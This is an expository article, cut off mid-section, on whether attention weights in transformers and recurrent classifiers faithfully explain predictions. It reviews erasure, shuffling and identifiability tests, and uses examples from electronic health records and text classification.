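# Does Attention Select the Relevant Inputs? Testing Sequence Models on Varied Data and Irregular Event Histories

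## What attention computes and what counts as relevant

Attention is a calculation that lets a neural network combine information from different places in a sequence, such as a sentence, a patient's medical record or a customer's purchases. For each place, the network computes weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of information from across the sequence, so places with larger weights have more influence. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a translation system almost entirely out of this calculation. They called the design the transformer, and it now underlies large language models and many models of medical and commercial data.

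Each weight belongs to a particular input, so anyone can colour the inputs by weight. Someone looking at the result may conclude that an event with a weight of 0.6 mattered, but whether that is right depends on what the model does with the weights and on what "mattered" means.

### From scores to weights

A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An item might be a word or part of a word in a text, or an event such as a diagnosis or blood test in a medical record. In self-attention, each position in the sequence takes in information from positions in the same sequence. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. It matches queries against keys, and the value is the content that a position passes on.

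To update one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with every key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). It divides each product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. This gives one score $s_j$ for each position $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

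$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes its output.

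Suppose a record lists a pneumonia diagnosis, a white blood cell count, a flu vaccination and an eye test, in that order. The model has to predict what comes next, so the query comes from the eye test, the latest event. Let the four scores be 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.61 for the pneumonia, 0.22 for the blood count, and 0.08 each for the vaccination and the eye test.

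A score of zero still gets a weight of 0.08 because an exponential never reaches zero. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11, 10 and 10 would give the same weights. A weight of 0.61 therefore has meaning only relative to the rest of the record.

The attention weights also account for only part of what reaches the prediction. The model averages values, so an event with a large weight and a value near zero adds almost nothing. Some positions, known as attention sinks, receive a large share of attention but carry little information for the task. The residual connection also bypasses attention by adding a position's own vector to the attention output. In the example, the eye test's weight on itself is only 0.08, but the residual connection still passes on its full representation. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, included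 this connection in SASRec, a transformer that recommends products from a person's past choices. They did so because the last item is often the most useful for predicting the next one, and repeated attention blends it with everything before it.

A transformer repeats this calculation many times. Within a layer, several heads (eight in the original transformer) work in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights. The model joins their outputs, multiplies them by another matrix, and passes each position through a small feed-forward network. The next layer starts from the result. In later layers, the vector at the "pneumonia" position already contains information about other events, so a weight on that position is a weight on a mixture of events. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M, a small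 model that predicts diseases from earlier diagnoses. Its 12 layers of 12 heads give 144 sets of weights for every position, so a single heat map shows either one set or an average of several.

Models that predict the future also need a mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. Kang and McAuley describe the mask under the heading "Causality", which here means only that later items cannot affect earlier predictions, not that one item causes another.

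### The early reading of the weights

Researchers have hoped from the start that attention weights could serve as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, and they printed examples in which heads appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence. Kang and McAuley applied the idea to event sequences. They describe SASRec as meant to identify, at each step, which past items are "relevant", and they supported this with heat maps in which average weights tended to be higher between films of the same category.

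That is evidence that the weights reflect similarity between films. It does not show whether the recommendations depended on the highly weighted films, or whether seeing one film led anyone to the next. Even so, *Transformer models in biomedicine*, a review, reports that most approaches to explaining transformers in biomedicine concentrate on attention weights.

### Four meanings of "relevant"

When someone claims that attention finds the relevant inputs, "relevant" can mean any of these:

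- The input is predictive: knowing it improves a forecast of the outcome in the data at hand.
- The model uses the input: changing or removing it would change the prediction.
- The input is a cause: changing it in the world would change the outcome.
- The input is convincing: a person who sees it accepts it as a good reason for the prediction.

The time of a blood test can be relevant to predicting a patient's survival, as well as the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied what predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm did better, with 93.0% surviving if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. This is because doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night.

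The hour of the test is predictive but not a cause, since moving the blood draw to the afternoon would not improve a patient's chance of survival. It is also not a very convincing reason, and a doctor who saw "4 am" highlighted on a heat map might well suspect a bug. The count itself does not cause the illness either, though it would look like a much better reason. Agniel and colleagues point out that in a bacterial infection, the bacteria make the patient ill and the raised count is a sign of them. The actual cause may not appear in the record.

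None of this shows which inputs a particular model uses. A model that receives only the date of each test cannot use the hour. If a model receives the full timestamp, it may rely heavily on the hour, but only testing that model can show whether it does. More refined measures of prediction don't establish causes either. Granger causality, for example, means only that the past of one event type improves the forecast of another beyond what the rest of the history provides.

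### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on explanations calls two of the four meanings faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

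People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because the ones that look sensible would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise keeping human judgement and human-supplied labels out of tests of faithfulness.

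Tests of explanations can easily build in human expectations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes a test based on grammatical agreement, which it attributes to Ding and Koehn. In "the nurses near the patient were", the word "nurses" determines the form of the verb, while "patient" is an attractor, a word that could mislead the model. If the model picks the right verb, a plausible explanation scores "nurses" above "patient". If it picks the wrong one, a plausible explanation scores "patient" above "nurses". This assumes that the attractor caused the mistake, which is a sensible guess, but the model may have failed for some other reason, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test.

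Checking faithfulness requires intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if removing the parts it marks as important degrades performance in proportion, which inspecting the weights alone cannot establish. Part of the difficulty is that different attention patterns can yield nearly identical predictions, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Heat maps also rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. When two events matter only in combination, a separate number for each can mislead even if it is computed carefully.

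Strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. "Faithful" has this meaning when applied to attention weights here.

### Two kinds of fault

Attention weights can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the model relies on a real cause. Suppose a model predicts death from a history that includes a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer and a blood test at 4 am. The cancer is a causal cue. The hour of the test is a spurious cue because it predicts death in the training data without causing it, and it could stop predicting death if the hospital changed its routine.

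| | The weights are faithful | The weights are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction depends on the cancer | The weights point to the cancer, and the simple reading is correct | The weights point to something else; the explanation is at fault |
| The prediction depends on the hour of the test | The weights point to the hour; the model is at fault, and the weights expose it | The weights point to the cancer; model and explanation are both at fault |

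If attention faithfully shows that a model relies on a spurious cue, the problem is in the model and has to be fixed through the data or the training. If attention is unfaithful, the problem is in the explanation, and retraining the model on better data may not fix it. The two problems also need different tests. Erasure, which removes an input and measures how much the prediction changes, can show that the model depends on the hour of the test, but not that this dependence is a mistake.

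The bottom right case is the dangerous one, because the picture looks the same as it would if the explanation were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other outcome.

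By contrast, attention that faithfully shows a model relying on a bad cue is useful. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers could spot and remove the rule because it was readable. Neural networks predicted more accurately and had surely learned the same pattern, but the project decided against using them on patients because nobody could see what else they had learned.

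Whether asthma is a spurious cue depends on the decision at stake. Asthma does lower deaths in this hospital population, because it triggers intensive care. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* traces the error to the question the project asked of its data. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the project wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The asthma pattern is sound for predicting survival in hospital, but using it to decide who can stay home could kill patients. Judging whether a model attends to the right things therefore requires stating what the prediction will be used for.

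### Why mixed data and event histories make selection harder

Heterogeneous data mix populations, sources or event types in which cues relate to outcomes differently. A cue that is informative in one group may be useless in another, but the model applies the same learned matrices to every group. Group membership can also become a cue. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a transformer on the blood tests of patients with either multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops a complication above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance. For metastatic disease, the model reached 0.73 on all patients together, but only 0.61 within myeloma and 0.64 within ovarian cancer. The researchers attributed the difference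 to the model telling the two cancers apart and exploiting how common the outcome is in each.

An event history is a time-stamped list of events, usually unevenly spaced. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) represents each event in a medical record as a time, a code and an optional value, and sorts the events by time. Unlike neighbouring words in a sentence, which are always one step apart, neighbouring events in a record may be days or years apart, and the gap can be more informative than the events on either side of it. Agniel and colleagues found a survival rate of 78.9% among patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after a previous count, compared with above 95% among patients with an abnormal count whose previous test was at least a year earlier. For 76 of the 210 kinds of test that they studied in pairs, the interval between tests was the best single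 predictor, ahead of the result.

This makes attention weights hard to interpret, because each weight belongs to an event and a gap is not an event. If a model uses a gap, the weight has to appear on a nearby event. Some designs reduce the problem. Shmatko and colleagues replaced the usual position numbers with the patient's age at each event. They also added artificial "no event" entries to the histories, one every five years on average, so that quiet periods have their own positions.

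Absent events raise the same difficulty. Attention cannot give weight to a missing record, but records are usually missing for a reason. A doctor may have seen no need for the test, or a whole source of data may have been unavailable. In the Boston data, the presence of a test order, regardless of the result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 kinds of test. Delphi-2M learned a similar pattern from the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort in which hospital records are available for only some participants. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and the model's predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times higher for people who had any other hospital data. Some of that difference may reflect real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues treat such effects as at least partly artefacts of how the data were assembled.

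Finally, patient histories vary widely in length, and sicker patients tend to have longer ones. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared surgical patients by the grade of illness that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A model can use this difference without interpreting any of the results. When Lübberstedt and colleagues gave a model only the number of measurements and the time they spanned, it reached an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model.

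Length also changes the weights directly. The average patient in the data of Wornow and colleagues has 1,364 events, and some patients have tens of thousands. If the four-event example grew to 1,364 events through added entries that score zero, the weight on the pneumonia diagnosis would drop from 0.61 to about 0.005, although its score would still be the highest in the record. Billing practices also distort the weights by causing the same diagnosis to reappear at visit after visit. If the pneumonia code appeared ten times in the short example, each time with a score of 2, each copy would have a weight below 0.1, but the ten together would receive 94% of the attention.

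## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

The main tests of attention weights date from a 2019 debate about models that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that the weights mostly fail to explain individual predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to which inputs matter. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that some of their experiments proved less than they seemed to.

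The models in this debate were small and were not transformers. Most contained a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, so its vector for each word also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer gave each word one weight, and a final layer turned the weighted average of the vectors into a prediction. Each prediction therefore had only one heat map, which made the maps easy to test. Jain and Wallace trained such models to judge film reviews, sort news articles, recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about short passages.

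Four of the tests need only a trained model, so it makes sense to start with them. The other three require training new models for comparison.

### Comparing attention with other measures

The quickest check compares the attention weights with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace used the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed, measures how strongly the prediction responds to a very small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure with attention using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation.

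For film reviews from the website IMDb, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. The two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the IMDb figure rose to about 0.65. Attention agrees much better with other measures when each word's vector describes only that word.

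The same pattern appears in medical text. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) used notes from intensive care and from patients who had hip or knee surgery to predict outcomes such as death within a year. Average correlations between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the recurrent models, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for models that process each word separately.

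A low correlation does not prove that attention is unfaithful, because gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally. An IMDb review of average length, 179 words, has 15,931 pairs, and most of them compare two words that hardly matter to the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out. They left open the possibility that attention identifies the few most important words well but ranks the rest badly. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this experiment convincing and criticized Jain and Wallace's other experiments instead.

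### Changing the weights

A more direct test is to change the weights and measure how much the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, kept the rest of the model fixed, and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out in the heat map of the weights, but the median change was only 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when a single word had a large weight. In the diabetes task, however, shuffling greatly changed the predictions for patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in the discharge summary reveal the diagnosis.

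If altering the attention weights barely changes a prediction, the result is hard to interpret, because the recurrent network may have copied the decisive information into so many positions that almost any set of weights will pick it up. The effect also depends on the task and the training. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that altering the weights does far more harm when a model compares two texts or generates new text than when it classifies a single text. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), recurrent classifiers with extra regularisation (added constraints during training) were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shuffling their attention weights did more harm.

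Besides shuffling the weights at random, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that highlighting the attended words is therefore misleading.

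Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search treated the attention weights as independent of the model. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The search bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so it may have found weights that the model would never produce. Jain and Wallace conceded that these weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

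Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be sound without being the only one. Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, the final layer computes a score

$$z = \sum_t a_t c_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on word $t$ and $c_t$ is the score that the text would get if that word had all the attention. Suppose "brilliant" and "moving" both have $c = 3$, "the" has $c = 0$, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The score is 2.4. Swapping the weights on "brilliant" and "moving" gives 2.4 again, although the model did in fact draw most of its score from "brilliant". A review of 179 words has 179 weights, and new weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must add up to 1 and give the same score. With that much freedom, it would be surprising if the search found nothing.

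Alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged therefore refute the claim that the prediction would have been different if the model had attended elsewhere, but not the claim that the words highlighted in the heat map pushed the prediction in the direction it took. Jain and Wallace would still prefer a model that highlights all the good reasons for its prediction, which is reasonable if a doctor or judge will act on the heat map. Developers can also train a model to give misleading weights while its predictions stay almost the same.

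### Erasing inputs

Serrano and Smith tested attention by erasure. They set the largest weight to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1 again, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their models classified reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten possible classes. In the main design, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences.

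Erasing the top sentence usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, as expected if the weights were faithful. But the size of the weight poorly predicted the size of the effect. Even when the top sentence's weight exceeded the random sentence's by 0.4, the two erasures often had nearly the same effect. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's answer. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

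To get past the repetition, they erased weights one after another, from the largest down, until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking the weights by gradient alone often needed fewer than ranking them by size. In every model with a network that mixed neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking beat the size ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost, and ranking by weight multiplied by gradient often did slightly better still. In some of the models, the answer changed only after a large share of several hundred words had been erased, which is too many for a useful explanation. Models without this mixing needed far fewer erasures, and attention ranked their inputs about as well as gradients did, or better.

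Two standard scores apply the same idea to a set of highlighted inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, credit ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, with establishing them. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its answer on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted part:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

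If the model used the highlighted inputs, removing them should substantially lower the predicted probability (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should barely change it (a sufficiency score near zero). Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with probability 0.78. The attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words left, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, a good result. Suppose that removing the two words instead leaves "a witty movie" with a probability of 0.70. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.08, a poor result, because "witty" is enough to keep the rating positive and the highlighted words were therefore not necessary.

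#### Unnatural inputs

Erasure produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. "Gorgeous seductive" is not a normal review, and the model's response may reflect the broken grammar as much as the missing words. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the test, filling the gaps with words from other texts. In the film example, the filled-in version "gorgeous a seductive an" lowers the probability to 0.61, so sufficiency rises from 0.06 to 0.17.

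They also compared each explanation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. This baseline is necessary because removing almost anything damages a prediction, which makes raw scores look impressive. A side experiment covered 120 combinations of model, task and score, with steps of written reasoning as the inputs. Raw scores and the comparison with random sets disagreed on comprehensiveness 44% of the time, and the raw score was nearly always the more favorable of the two.

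The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the most attention beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion, a clear pass, but only 42.6%, worse than chance, when other words replaced them. On long film reviews, the same model's score rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very little normal text. Qwen 2.5 scored about 77% with both methods on the sentence task. Switching methods changed whether the result met the threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. A single erasure method is clearly not enough, but agreement between two is good evidence.

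Under the stricter condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a test is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses. Developers can meet this condition by first fine-tuning the model on damaged inputs. But as Basu and Chakraborty point out, the test then describes the fine-tuned model, not the one in use. Event histories add complications because deleting a purchase changes the order of the rest, and deleting a diagnosis widens a gap in time.

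#### Self-repair

The rest of a network can also make up for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. If one head of a transformer stops passing on a cue, a head in a later layer may get the same cue from elsewhere, and the prediction hardly changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the related problem of redundancy. Suppose two heads both pass on a pneumonia diagnosis, and either is enough to keep a patient's predicted risk at 0.8. Disabling both heads lowers the risk to 0.3, but disabling only one leaves it at 0.8, so anyone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

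If erasing a part has little effect, the model can do without that part but may still have used it. Disabling parts in groups helps to expose this redundancy. Researchers can also replace a disabled head's output with its average over many inputs instead of with zero, which keeps the later layers closer to their normal conditions. Serrano and Smith faced less of this problem because only a final layer came after the weights they erased.

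### Training models for comparison

If the earlier tests are inconclusive, the next step is to test whether the task requires attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same recurrent classifier with equal weights on all words. The table gives their results as F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct (1 is perfect). The last three columns come from a later test that replaced the recurrent model with a simple one that processes each word separately.

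| Task | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, weights from the recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
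| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the last three tasks, using equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks, because they could learn nothing about attention in general by changing the weights there.

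Training a model with equal attention weights is a different test from making the weights equal in a finished model. *Staying True to Your Word* reports that any change to the attention weights of a trained diabetes classifier reduced its F1 score to 0, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter's version, which had equal weights from the start, reached 0.706 because the rest of the network had adapted. The equal-weights baseline therefore shows whether a task requires learned attention, but a model trained with learned attention may still depend on it even when the task does not require it.

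Attention can also improve a model's predictions even when the particular weights it learned matter little. In the study of clinical notes, Jain and colleagues found that adding attention raised the AUROC of recurrent models by about 0.1, including from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year. They then replaced the learned weights with fixed ones from logistic regression, a simple method that gives each word the same strength wherever it appears. A model trained with the fixed weights reached 0.82 for death within a year, and in the other four tasks the AUROCs with fixed and learned weights were within 0.03 of each other, although the weights themselves often differed considerably. A hospital could therefore get similarly good predictions with very different heat maps, depending on which version it installed.

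#### Random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so models with the same data and design can end up with different attention weights if their random seeds differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds to see how much variation is normal. The weights were surprisingly stable on the single sentences, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much between seeds that the very different weights in Jain and Wallace's search no longer looked remarkable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also singles out the diabetes data for unstable attention, and reports that averaging a model's parameters during training made the weights more consistent.

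Variation across seeds is a good reason not to treat one model's heat map as a fact about the disease or the task. Each map may still be faithful to its own model, because two models may rely on different words.

#### Frozen weights in a simpler model

In their last check of this kind, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights from the trained recurrent model and used them in the simple model. If the weights were arbitrary, they would not help a different model. They helped on all four tasks, as the table shows. On diabetes, the simple model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the frozen weights.

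This is strong evidence that the weights carry information about which words predict the outcome, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. The weights could mark useful words for the simple model even if the recurrent model got much of its information from other positions, where its network had mixed in the same content. If the weights pass this test, the highlighted words are predictive, but a practitioner still needs an erasure test to find out whether the original model used them.

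### The formal argument

There is also a mathematical reason why different weights can give the same result. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) sets it out for a single attention head. Put the head's weights in a matrix $A$, with one row for each position that receives information. Let $T$ be the matrix of values after the head's output projection, so that the head's contribution is $AT$. If a row vector $\tilde{a}$ satisfies $\tilde{a}T = 0$, then adding it to a row of weights $a$ changes nothing:

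$$(a + \tilde{a})T = aT$$

A sequence of $n$ positions has $n - \text{rank}(T)$ independent directions of this kind. The rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a head's value vectors, which was 64 in the original transformer. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one more direction. For a medical record with 1,364 events, the average in the data of Wornow and colleagues, the weights can therefore change in at least 1,299 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Such weights are called unidentifiable because the output does not determine them.

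*On Identifiability in Transformers* reports that, in practice, much of the attention a transformer gives to the marker between sentences lies in directions that have no effect on the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a narrower definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head could produce them. This addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights chosen by hand.

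Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They accept that raw weights can be unidentifiable, but propose removing the part that has no effect. Their "efficient attention" projects each row of weights onto the space spanned by the columns of $T$ and a column of ones. Weights that give the same head output then have the same efficient version, which still sums to 1. Naim and Asher say it also contains no negative numbers, so it can be read as a set of shares, like ordinary attention.

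That last claim is false. The proof holds for two positions but not for three. For example, three positions with values 1, 2 and 4 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an output of 1.04. The efficient weights, about 0.70, 0.43 and −0.13, give the same output and add up to 1, but one is negative.

The rest of the proposal does not depend on this claim. Naim and Asher tested the proposal on recurrent classifiers like those of 2019. Replacing the original weights with the efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra guarantees. When they compared the original weights with very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions, the efficient versions of the two sets were close to each other. When they subtracted every weight from 1 and projected the result, the efficient weights changed greatly and the predictions changed too. This is an extreme change, though, so we can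 learn little from it about the modest differences in weight that people read off a heat map.

One can define a version of attention that a head's output determines uniquely, but heat maps normally show a different version. Naim and Asher also find that efficient weights tend to be close to uniform, which may explain why equal weights did so little harm in the 2019 experiments. Removing the ineffective part may therefore leave the map with little contrast to interpret.

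### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The 2019 results do not carry over directly to today's transformers. The recurrent classifiers mixed information across words before applying attention, so they could often manage with equal attention weights. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Naim and Asher point out that without attention, only the feed-forward part would remain, and it could not match the full model's performance. Attention as a whole must therefore matter in any task that depends on context.

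A single attention weight is no easier to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent classifier. A recurrent classifier has one set of attention weights, directly before the final layer, while a transformer has many sets, and its later layers can make up for what an experimenter removes from earlier ones. The task is often different too. Serrano and Smith checked for changes in a model's choice among five or ten classes. They warned that this test would be too crude for a model that chooses among thousands of possible next words, because almost anything might change its choice.

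Two studies from 2026 test attention by intervention in newer models. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) examines a detector of fake voices that faces two kinds of attack: synthetic speech and replay, in which an attacker plays a recording of the real speaker. The detector combines a large pretrained speech network with a small set of hand-designed acoustic features, such as irregularities in the voice and traces of the recording equipment. Six groups of these features supply the queries, and thirteen layers of the speech network supply the keys and values. The attention map shows how much each group attends to each layer, so "input" here means a layer, not a moment in the recording.

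Won removed one layer at a time from the attention calculation and measured how much the error rate rose. If attention is faithful, removing the layers with the most attention should raise the error rate the most. For replay attacks it did, with a rank correlation of +0.62 between a layer's attention weight and the rise in error (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of faithfulness. When Won resampled the recordings, the average attention maps correlated with one another at about 0.99 in both conditions, so their stability did not indicate whether attention was faithful.

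A further experiment suggests why the conditions differ. Removing the hand-designed features raised the error rate for replay from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The attention belongs to a branch of the model that reduces errors for replay but increases them for synthetic speech, and the weights were informative where the branch helped. This explanation is plausible, but the correlations rest on only thirteen layers in one model. Won also notes that neighbouring layers can compensate for a missing one, so the test may have missed faithfulness for synthetic speech, and the correlation of −0.28 does not show that attention favours the wrong layers.

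In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays in language models that predict the next word, carrying information forward from earlier text. If so, more attention to these tokens should help a model use its context. They added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every head and first checked that attention to them increased. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

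Shifting attention mostly did not improve the models' use of context. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, though this result rests on only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved over short distances and got worse over longer ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya first checked that attention had shifted, which was good practice because a null result could otherwise mean that it hadn't. However, they confirmed the shift only for words five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The models are also small by current standards, and adding the same constant in every head is a crude change that could help some heads and disrupt others.

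Dangal and Shakya also compared different models on how quickly their average attention declines with distance and how well they retrieve a name from earlier text. They conclude that the decline does not predict retrieval, but their main comparison does not support this. At a distance of 80 tokens (words or parts of words), attention had fallen further in the smaller Llama model than in OPT-1.3B, and Llama was also worse at retrieval, as one would expect if the decline did predict retrieval. Llama ranked the right name above three others in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84.0% for OPT-1.3B.

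In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. This damaged predictions less than inserting random words did, and in the larger Llama model it moved the correct word up the ranking. An added comma gives the model an extra position with a new vector computed from the text so far, whereas raising the attention on an existing comma only makes the model draw more heavily on a vector it already has. Dangal and Shakya infer that commas contribute through the content of their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. However, they inserted the random words at random places, so some of the advantage may come from the commas' positions.

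## Estimating what each input contributes

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, the residual connection and the mixing of inputs in earlier layers, so they can differ greatly from how much each event actually contributes. Researchers have proposed several corrections, including multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector and fitting a second model that predicts importance from the weights.

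### Weights and value vectors

Since a head's output is a sum of weighted value vectors, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length, or norm, of each one:

$$\text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i = \|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$$

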